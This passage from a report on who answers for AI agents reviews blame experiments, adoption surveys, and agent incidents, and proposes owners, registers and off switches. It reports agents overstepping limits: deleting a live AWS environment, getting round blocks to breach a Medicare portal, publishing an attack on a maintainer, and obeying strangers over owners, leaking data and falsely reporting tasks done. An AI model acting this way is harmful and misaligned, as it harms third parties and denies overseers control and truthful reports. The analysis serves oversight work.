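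*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were surprisingly willing to treat AI as responsible, even though the researchers had tried to separate moral responsibility from merely causing the harm. In three studies, *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blamed an AI more if they saw it as having a human-like mind, and Joo warned that AI could become a scapegoat. A company that gives its agent a name and a personality may therefore shift some of the blame onto something that cannot pay a fine or explain itself to a court.

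These experiments support a weaker idea than Elish's. A human's presence can draw blame away from the machine and its maker, but observers do not consistently blame the nearest human. Participants learn everything at once, including what the machine did wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether it matters when people learn each fact, as Elish thought. Researchers could test that by giving participants the same facts in a different order.

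### No experiment with a real budget cut

The experiments on care deserve more weight than the ones on blame, because researchers recorded what people did and not just their opinions about an invented crash. But most participants were students or online volunteers who worked for about an hour and risked at most a few dollars. A reviewer who sees the same kind of case for two years may grow careless or become very good at spotting errors, and a short experiment cannot show which.

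None of these experiments tested whether cost pressure makes human reviewers check less. Srinivasan and colleagues came closest with their AI agents. The cost limit on the sepsis task was the same for every team, so it cannot explain why teams did worse than single agents. On the consulting task, they varied the pressure by giving some agents neutral instructions and telling others to put business first. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did worse than a single agent under both sets of instructions, which suggests that responsibility can diffuse without extra commercial pressure.

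Workload has had more attention. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people were poor at noticing failures of a consistently reliable automated system when they had two other tasks at the same time, but not when watching it was their only task. This supports the worry about overloaded reviewers, although the researchers added tasks rather than cutting the time for each case. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, shortage of time and productivity targets push reviewers to accept a system's recommendations routinely. That is plausible, but the commentary did not measure this effect in a workplace.

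A proper test would need two stages, because a budget cut first affects what managers decide and then what reviewers can do. In the first, participants could act as managers of an office like the invented one with 1,000 applications a day and decide how many reviewers to keep. A random half would get a tight budget and the rest a generous one. In the second, other participants would review cases in which the researchers had planted errors, with two, five or 19 minutes for each. Half of each group could stop the system when they found a pattern of errors, while the others would have only the title of owner.

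If managers with tight budgets kept fewer reviewers, and reviewers with less time caught fewer errors, that would be good evidence that pressure to cut costs can remove a check that works. If reviewers with 19 minutes caught no more errors than those with two, the cause would more likely be over-reliance on the machine or the difficulty of the cases, and paying for more reviewers would waste money. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 60% would take about 80 planted errors in each group, or more in practice, because one careless reviewer would miss several.

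Even this would leave out the fear of losing a job. A government agency that had already decided to cut its reviewers could include that fear in an experiment by making the cuts first in randomly chosen offices and sending every office the same made-up applications before and after. The agency would then know how many errors each office caught, and it could still reverse the cuts.

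## Surveys of why companies adopt AI and who is responsible for it

An experiment with real budget cuts would be hard to arrange, but researchers can ask companies why they adopted AI and who is responsible for it. Consultancies and software firms that sell help with AI run many of these surveys, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### How many companies adopt AI to cut costs

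The share of companies that use AI to save money ranges from 15% to about 80%, depending on the survey. The high figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. About 80% of those whose organisations used AI said the aims included efficiency (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). McKinsey gave cutting costs by automating workflows as an example of efficiency, but a factory that used AI to waste less steel could also say yes without planning to cut any jobs.

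In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) discussed a survey of 5,000 firms. Only 15% of those that used AI gave lower labour costs as a reason, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported, although firms that used AI mainly to cut these costs tended to hire fewer people and lay off more. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, analysed answers that about 6,000 firms gave the central bank in 2025. It also found that firms mainly wanted better business processes and that saving on staff was secondary. These surveys are more trustworthy than most because the bank has no AI services to sell.

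American finance executives gave a similar answer. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. About 24% of the main panel replied. The executives rated each reason for investing in AI from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). More efficient production averaged 2.9 and lower labour costs averaged 2.0, or "moderately important", according to the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026). Labour costs mattered more to firms with at least 500 employees (2.3) than to smaller ones (1.9). Large organisations were also more likely to be expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said they were doing this, compared with 22% from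 smaller ones.

These ratings may understate how much companies want to save on staff. Labour productivity is output per worker, so it rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer people. An executive who plans to cut staff in this way can therefore truthfully tick "productivity".

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank's economists counted only announced cuts, so they missed hiring freezes and workers who left and weren't replaced. As of June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

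The count could also be too high, because companies may blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises this possibility, and monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas give some reason to suspect it. Employers attributed a record 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026, about 40% of the cuts they announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's ability to replace people can't explain a 97% drop in five months, but a few very large announcements in May could, and so could a change in what companies want investors to hear.

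Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. For example, a company might close its complaints team to pay for software that writes advertisements. No person or software would then handle the complaints, whereas in the invented benefits office the software took over the reviewers' decisions.

### Cutting jobs before the gains arrive

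Executives often believe AI has produced gains before those gains appear in their accounts. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives, who thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. In a company of 1,000 people, a 1.8% gain equals the work of about 18 employees and a 0.6% gain equals the work of about six, so a manager who cut 18 jobs based on the first figure could end up 12 people short.

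The shortfall might be temporary. The gain executives perceived in 2025 was about the same as the gain their forecasts implied for 2026, and Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably just slow to catch up. John Graham, one of the researchers, was more sceptical in March. According to Fortune (2026), he described the productivity executives report as more of a wish than a realised fact.

McKinsey's results are similar. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But the survey also suggests that many companies wait before cutting jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in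 both years. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

Very large companies seem quicker to cut jobs. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% reported workforce reductions, according to Angelo (2026). Gartner found no correlation between these reductions and a higher return on investment. In an August article in Fortune (2026), researchers compared layoff announcements with financial results and millions of employee reviews. They argued that layoffs made in the name of AI cancel out the expected gain because the remaining staff turn against the technology. That is plausible, but companies already in trouble may be more likely both to announce layoffs and to have unhappy staff.

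The kinds of job affected suggest that some of the lost jobs may have included checks on decisions, though none of this evidence shows that they did. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. For office and administrative support, the executives mentioned replacement about twice as often as enhancement. This group includes bookkeeping and auditing clerks, who might notice an odd invoice, and customer service staff, who are the first to hear when something has gone wrong.

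Some companies have reversed such cuts. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant. Two cases don't show how common reversals are. Problems in customer service may also be easier to notice than others, because managers can see when calls increase. If a company cut the people who checked its refusals, it might not notice a problem until a customer successfully challenged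 one.

### Who is supposed to answer for the agents

Surveys about who is responsible for AI agents are weaker evidence than surveys about why companies adopt AI. Most of the figures on responsibility come from companies that sell advice or software for governing AI, and worrying results are good for their business.

In early 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG found that about 54% of the organisations it surveyed were actively deploying agents, and 63% required a person to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier (*As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable*, 2026). The increase is encouraging, but requiring a check doesn't ensure that it is done properly. The invented office kept its review rule even when reviewers had no time for a real check.

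Other surveys asked leaders to assess their own arrangements. *AI agents are the new employees nobody onboarded* (Heera, 2026) cites a Gartner finding that 13% of business and IT leaders thought their organisation had adequate governance for agents, and a Deloitte report in which 21% of organisations had a mature model for governing them. Heera works for phData, a consultancy that sells help with this problem. Respondents could interpret "adequate" and "mature" as they liked, and an outsider can't tell from either word whether a particular person can stop an agent.

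Allwork.Space (2026) reports that more than a third of leaders had no formal plan for governing agents, and that a similar share were not confident they could quickly shut down a system that was causing harm. If a company's leaders can't stop an agent, the person they name as its owner probably can't either.

In a separate survey that Heera also cites, McKinsey found that organisations with explicit ownership of responsible AI scored an average of 2.6 on its maturity scale, while those without a clearly accountable owner scored 1.8. This doesn't establish that naming an owner caused the higher score, because an organisation that takes AI risks seriously is likely to appoint someone and do many other sensible things too. McKinsey also counted an audit function or an ethics team as ownership, so an organisation could qualify without having one person who must answer for its AI.

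Some companies have a committee instead. In Heera's experience, these AI councils write principles well but are bad at making decisions about particular agents, while the heads of technology, data and finance each look after part of the system. This is the problem of many hands again, although Heera is describing his clients and has not counted how many fit this pattern.

These figures do not measure what share of companies keep a register of their agents or name an owner for each one, or how often security staff are responsible for agents they have no authority to switch off.

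### What "we have an owner" can mean

Even a survey that asked directly about owners could mislead. Suppose a company truthfully says that each of its 60 agents has a named owner, but its register lists Priya, the head of information security, as the owner of all 60. She has one eight-hour day a week for the job, or eight minutes per agent.

One of the agents negotiates prices with customers and starts offering discounts of 40%. Priya may spot this in the logs if she picks the right eight minutes. But only the sales director can switch the agent off, and he would rather wait until the end of the quarter, when his sales figures are due. Priya is a nominal owner, with too little time to monitor the agent and no authority to stop it. A quarterly committee might do no better, since the discounts could continue for three months before it discussed them.

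Another company might make its sales director the owner, give him a few hours a week to read the logs and let him stop the agent himself. It would also have to make sure he did not gain from the discounts. Both companies would give the same answer to the survey. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to ask how many agents each owner has and whether the owner can stop one without permission. They could also ask when an owner last stopped one.

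Pressure to use AI may weaken ownership further. In a survey of 2,400 employees and executives by WRITER and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 60% of companies planned to lay off staff who could not or would not use AI, according to Fair Play Talks. WRITER sells AI software, so it has an interest in making adoption look urgent. But if the figure is roughly right, an owner who keeps stopping an agent to check its work has reason to worry about seeming unable or unwilling to use AI.

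### Whether cost-cutters have weaker ownership

None of these surveys shows whether companies that adopt AI mainly to cut costs are worse at holding someone responsible for it. The survey that Allwork.Space describes covered both subjects and found that 69% of companies were cutting jobs for AI, but the companies without a governance plan may not be the ones cutting jobs. If 35% of the same group of companies had no plan, the share cutting jobs without one could be anywhere from 4% to 35%.

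McKinsey's survey gives weak support to the idea that companies interested only in savings take less care. Respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit, and with significant value, were about as likely as others to pursue efficiency, but more likely to also pursue growth or innovation and to be working on more of the risks. However, McKinsey grouped these respondents by profit and not by motive, there were only 92 of them, and they also spent more on AI. McKinsey could make a better comparison with its existing data, because it asked the same people about their objectives and about whether they had decided when a person must check an AI system's output.

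A proper test would have to look at individual agents, because a company may use one to save money on invoices and another to find new customers. A single answer about the company's motives would miss that difference. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) makes the same argument about AI research in general. Only four of the 44 recent studies of firms he reviewed recorded what the AI was for.

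For each agent, researchers would need the purpose stated in the business case and any job cuts meant to pay for it, both recorded before launch so that nobody could revise the motive later. They would also need to know whether the agent had an accountable owner or only a nominal one. They could then compare agents meant to save money with agents meant to raise revenue within the same company, so that differences in size or culture between companies could not explain the result. If 60% of the revenue agents and 50% of the cost-saving agents had an accountable owner, researchers would need about 390 agents of each kind to detect the difference reliably, and more in practice because agents in the same company tend to be similar.

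The comparison would also have to allow for what the agents do and how experienced each firm is with AI. An agent that sorts invoices may need less supervision than one that sets prices, so weaker ownership of cost-saving agents might be sensible. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find* reports that firms at an early stage of adoption often cite cost reductions, while intensive users are more often interested in growth. Firms new to AI have also had less time to appoint owners. A survey could therefore find cost-cutting and weak ownership together even if neither caused the other.

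Governments could supply some of the data soonest. Castellacci used an American federal inventory of 3,611 AI applications to classify systems by purpose, among other things. If agencies added each system's owner and whether that person could switch it off, researchers could run a first version of the test on public bodies. They could then follow the same systems through the next round of budget cuts to see which owners lost staff, time or authority.

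## Incidents with AI agents inside and outside companies

Incidents show whether anyone actually stopped an AI agent, not just whether companies say in surveys that someone could. Only a few incidents have a public record detailed enough to establish who gave the agent its task, who could have stopped it, who took the blame and what changed afterwards.

### Kiro and the December 2025 outage

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power, could not use Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they are spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. Four people who knew about the outage told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran in, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided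 to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

The next day Amazon published a rebuttal, which blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Other remarks by its spokespeople fill in the company's side:

| | Employees, as the *Financial Times* reported them | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquiries |
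| Why Kiro could do it | It had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Explanation | Engineers let an agent work without intervening, which made an outage foreseeable | An engineer's tools were set up wrongly, and the use of AI was a coincidence |
| Other outages | At least one more | None in AWS |

The two accounts mostly agree about what happened. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change, and the employees also say that permissions were too wide. Both sides could be right about the disputed second outage, because an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company could therefore have had two outages, only one of them in AWS.

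Accounts of the outage differ over responsibility. Amazon argues that the same permissions could have led to the same outage with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. This is a good reason to think that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but it doesn't show that Kiro made no difference. An engineer who had to delete a working system by hand might have asked a colleague first.

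The most important detail in the employees' account is that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon normally required that approval, but it treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them. Two people have thought about a change when one engineer writes it and another reads it, but if an agent writes it and the engineer lets it run, possibly nobody has. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes that setting, but Amazon did not say in its statement whether the setting was on.

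By calling the incident "user error", Amazon implied that the engineer was at fault. The engineer had set the task and could presumably have stopped it, but may not have chosen the "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon has not said who did. Blaming the user also protects a product that Amazon sells to other companies, so the engineer may be an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The comparison is loose, since Amazon did not publicly name the engineer and none of the reports mentions a punishment. The employees' account may also be biased, because people who dislike a new tool have a reason to tell a journalist about its failures.

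Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Peer review is an ordinary remedy for human mistakes, so these changes conflict less with the claim of user error than The Decoder suggested. However, only the company could require a second person's approval for such a change, so the lack of that requirement was the company's failure, even if the engineer also made a mistake.

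### Usage targets, job cuts and the outages in Amazon's shop

Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A target like this rewards engineers for giving work to the agent but not for checking the results. Still, an engineer could meet it by asking Kiro one harmless question a week, and no published evidence shows that the target influenced the engineer involved in the December outage.

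Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, before the Kiro outage, and another 16,000 in January 2026, after it. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said the October cuts were mainly about the company's culture, not money or AI.

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several Amazon engineers said the cuts had left their teams handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused the recent outages. The engineers' remarks are evidence that some teams were busier, but not that cutting a particular job removed a check. The cuts announced in October cannot have caused a much larger AWS outage that lasted 15 hours, because it happened about a week before the announcement. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

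The March report was mainly about several outages at Amazon's online shop. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the common factors. It also said that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for some new uses of AI, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

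Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date page on the company's internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. The note and the reply may both be accurate, since the note described recent months and Amazon counted outages from a single week.

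The headline said that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. A manager may have asked for such approvals without the company considering the request a formal requirement, but this is a guess. Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial claims.

The wiki page incident was small, but it is hard to say who should answer for it. Someone let the page go out of date, someone else connected the AI tool to the wiki, an engineer trusted the tool's answer, and the people who designed the shop's systems let one error do a lot of damage. A senior engineer's signature would have helped only if that engineer had known the page was wrong or had taken the time to find out. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance.

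### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

The Amazon incidents stayed inside the company and involved its own agents and engineers, so its managers could find out what had happened and order changes. If an agent damages someone else's system, the victim depends on the agent's operator to admit it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model was assigned to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt,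 operates the portal.

Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The portal does not hold patients' records, and investigators had found no sign that the agent reached any. OpenAI first told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to passwords or other credentials. EconoTimes later reported that OpenAI said the model had obtained some, so the company's understanding of the breach may have changed.

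OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the models accessed Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation, so perhaps nobody at the company ever wanted to know about skin medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later searched its records for similar behaviour, the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reading one billion runs at one second each would take a person nearly 32 years without a break, so a human reviewer could not realistically have caught this run while it was happening.

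OpenAI could have stopped the agent by limiting in advance what it could reach. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, yet it had access to the live internet. OpenAI has since blocked that access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. Services Australia also contributed to the failure, because its server carried out instructions without requiring an account or password. The Australian government later ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

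### The 97 days before the public knew

OpenAI told the BBC that it learned of the breach only in August, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports. Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November make it possible to see where the rest of the time went:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Probably nobody for most of this time |
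| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, then the national cyber security centre and the responsible minister |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office and senior security officials |

The first date is in Australian time, and OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, possibly a little earlier. Monitoring failed for the first 54 days. For the next 29, OpenAI knew what its agent had done but did not report it to the government, so ministers could not question the company about the breach and Services Australia could not repair the flaw.

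OpenAI then sent its notice at 2:42 am to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. He said OpenAI staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

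The explanation is believable, since a researcher who notices a flaw in a stranger's website would normally write to such an address. But OpenAI's own agent had exploited this flaw, so the company owed the government an account of its conduct as well as a warning about the server. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had the job of giving that account. Albanese told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the choice of address were unacceptable.

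OpenAI took the blame as a company. Albanese referred to its "research team" and Kwon to "people" who thought of the matter as technical, but neither publicly named who gave the agent internet access or who decided how to notify the government. Parliament did question a senior executive, which is more accountability than most people harmed by Robodebt saw while that scheme was running. Nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI had removed a safeguard to save money.

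Kwon said OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately and had introduced a way to intervene at once if its agents proved capable of unauthorised actions. The government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review and plans to create an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

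These plans have not yet closed the gap. Officials would consider reporting deadlines under the recommendations, which set no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer.

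The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI models from causing harm. Britain applies a similar test to senior managers in finance, but the Australian offence would apply to the company. Unless the law also required the company to name a responsible person, OpenAI could pay a fine for the next breach without anyone having to explain who made which decisions.

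### An attack by an agent with an unknown operator

Albanese knew whom to call. In February 2026, however, an agent built with OpenClaw, the open-source software that Nguyen and colleagues examined, attacked a man who had no way to find out who ran it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps decide which outside contributions to accept into Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change intended to make the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project's maintainers want a person who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and speculated about his insecurities. It had searched his past work on the project for material.

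Shambaugh described the episode on his blog. The agent later posted an apology, which did not identify who was behind it. After some days, an anonymous person wrote that they ran the agent, had not told it to attack Shambaugh, and had not read the post before it appeared. If this is true, the operator gave the agent a general goal of contributing to scientific software and left it to work out how to deal with people who turned down its contributions. Nobody can check this account without knowing who the operator is, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to give the same account.

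The operator was in charge of the agent and could have stopped it at any time. There was still a gap in accountability because nobody could question the operator. Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code and publish a reply, but he couldn't demand an explanation or make the operator take the post down.

Cost pressure does not explain this case either, since the agent apparently belonged to a private individual and did not replace anyone who used to check its work. Matplotlib's rule about human contributors required a person who could explain the change, which is a small version of what a company needs. The rule protected the program's code, but it could not prevent an agent from publishing an attack through a website that the project did not control.

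### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

An agent with a known owner may still do things for somebody else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this by setting up six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, an email account, memory that lasted between conversations, and its own isolated cloud computer. Each owner had configured their agent and could change or withdraw its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

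The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, including some that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which had anything to do with the person asking. Another refused to hand over a Social Security number but later disclosed it to the same person, along with bank and medical details. (The researchers had invented the identity.)

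In another case, a woman who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a more drastic step, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner had to reinstall the program by hand and found the email still in the online mailbox.

The owner in that case had full authority over the agent but learned what it had done only afterwards. The agents ran day and night, so no owner could watch one constantly. Other agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so an owner who relied on an agent's reports would sometimes have been misinformed.

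This makes it harder to say who gave an agent its task. Suppose a company's finance director owns an agent that handles invoices, and a contractor gets it to send him the payroll file. The company's register would list the finance director as the owner, although she did not request this and might have refused. She could fairly answer for giving the agent access to the payroll. The contractor should answer for asking, and perhaps the supplier should answer for selling an agent that followed instructions from anyone. Shapira and colleagues raise the same question about their own results and leave it open.

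The study tested whether agents could be made to fail and did not estimate how often they do. As when security experts try to break into a building, one success was enough to prove a weakness. The participants were experts looking for weaknesses, the agents had very few restrictions, and some of the software was buggy. Several attempts failed. For example, the agents refused to tamper with data or to help forge the sender of an email. The study is good evidence that an agent can act for the wrong person, but a company with tighter permissions and newer models might see this much less often.

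The researchers published the study's conversations, so readers can check who asked for what. The public has no comparable record of Amazon's outages or the attack on Shambaugh.

### Which incidents become public

Companies and governments choose much of what outsiders learn about agents. Amazon published its account of the December outage after the *Financial Times* had reported it. The Australian government released its correspondence about the Medicare breach because a senator asked for it, but has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons.

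OpenAI found the June Medicare breach in Australia only because it was reviewing its records after another incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice the July attack until well after others had contained it.

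Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI also failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. Publicly known incidents are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative part of the total. They overrepresent companies that journalists watch closely and harms that outsiders could notice.

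Nobody has published a count of the agents that caused no trouble. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not released the figures needed to check this. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes in a month and ten of them cause outages, eight of which involve an agent. If agents helped with 8,000 of the changes, the outage rate is one in 1,000 with or without an agent, and agents are involved in most of the outages only because they helped with most of the changes. If they helped with only 2,000, changes made with an agent are 16 times as likely to cause an outage as changes made without one.

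Even the second result could mislead, because engineers may give agents the riskier jobs, or those nobody has time to do properly. To find out whether its savings had weakened a check, a company would also have to record who reviewed each change and how long the review took. Most companies that use coding agents already log their changes and outages, so recording these two details as well would take little extra work.

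## Giving each AI agent an accountable owner

Logs of what agents do are of little use unless it is somebody's job to read them and step in. A company that wants one accountable owner for each agent has to give that person four things: authority to stop the agent, information about what it does, time to use the information, and a forum, in Bovens's sense, that asks the owner questions. The first three let the owner prevent harm, and the forum gives the owner a reason to try.

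A company can check all four before anything goes wrong:

| The owner needs | How to check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Ask the owner to stop the agent on an ordinary working day, without anyone's permission, and time it |
| Information | Ask the owner what the agent did yesterday, then compare the answer with the logs |
| Time | Divide the hours set aside for the job by the number of cases that need the owner's attention |
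| A forum | Find out who last questioned the owner and what changed as a result |

An owner who fails any of the first three checks is an owner in name only. An owner without a forum may do the job well but answers to nobody for it.

Parts of such a design already exist. The most detailed official guide is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary. Australia has gone further and made owners compulsory in its federal government, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The policy covers most agencies outside defence and intelligence (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). They have until mid-December 2026 to designate an owner for each use of AI within its scope (Digital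 Transformation Agency, *Strategy and oversight*).

The United States is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and asked the public how it should work. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but no practice guide yet. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI.)

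Microsoft already offers a system, Entra Agent ID, that requires a sponsor for each agent identity. The sponsor is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator, an optional role that software can fill, so the sponsor is closer to an accountable owner.

### A register of agents

A register lists a company's agents and who owns them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian agencies to record details of each AI system, including what it does, its business objective, its risk before and after safeguards, and its owner's name and email address. The compulsory fields don't include what the system can access or who can turn it off. A company should add both, along with the owner's deputy, the hours set aside for the owner's role, and when someone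 last tested the off switch. The company could also record how much each agent was meant to save and which jobs it replaced, giving researchers data they lack on whether cost-cutting agents have weaker owners.

Australian government agencies register each use of AI rather than each agent. One use, such as answering letters from the public, might involve 50 agents. If a system has several uses, the Digital Transformation Agency lets an agency treat them as a single complex case or give each its own owner. A company could create a separate entry for anything it might need to stop separately. For example, if the agent that drafts replies can keep running while the one that issues refunds is off, each would get its own entry.

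People forget to fill in registers, particularly for an agent they built in an afternoon. IMDA therefore recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system, to prevent "agent sprawl", the spread of agents that nobody manages centrally. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID works roughly like this. *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes a single list showing each agent's owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs. But such a list will miss any agent that runs on an employee's own login.

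### A separate identity and a usable off switch

Employees often give agents their own passwords, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists. Suppose Dana lends her login to an agent, and her account deletes a customer's file. The log records the deletion under Dana's name, so her manager can't tell whether she deleted the file or the agent did so on its own. Her manager also can't stop the agent without locking Dana out. If the agent has its own identity, the log records its actions under its own name, and someone can switch it off while Dana keeps working.

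A separate identity also allows separate permissions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, for a limited time, and never more than the person who authorises it has. A clerk who may approve payments of up to $1,000 could not create an agent that approves $5,000. Booth and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how to set the minimum when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. This is hard because an agent with too little access keeps interrupting people to ask for more. NIST warns that people who receive too many of these requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

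Giving an agent an identity is only part of giving it an owner, though. Guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The article's statement that "every agent should have a human owner" comes from a commentator, not from the guidance.

*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an online record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that since September the documentation no longer allows sponsors to turn an agent back on. Sponsors can still disable an agent, or delete it in a way that others can reverse, but a technical owner or an administrator has to restart it. This is sensible, because a sales director who wants the agent running again before the end of the quarter has to persuade a second person and cannot just pressure the sponsor.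 But a sponsor who isn't sure how quickly IT will restart an agent may hesitate to stop it.

### Tracing an action to whoever authorised it

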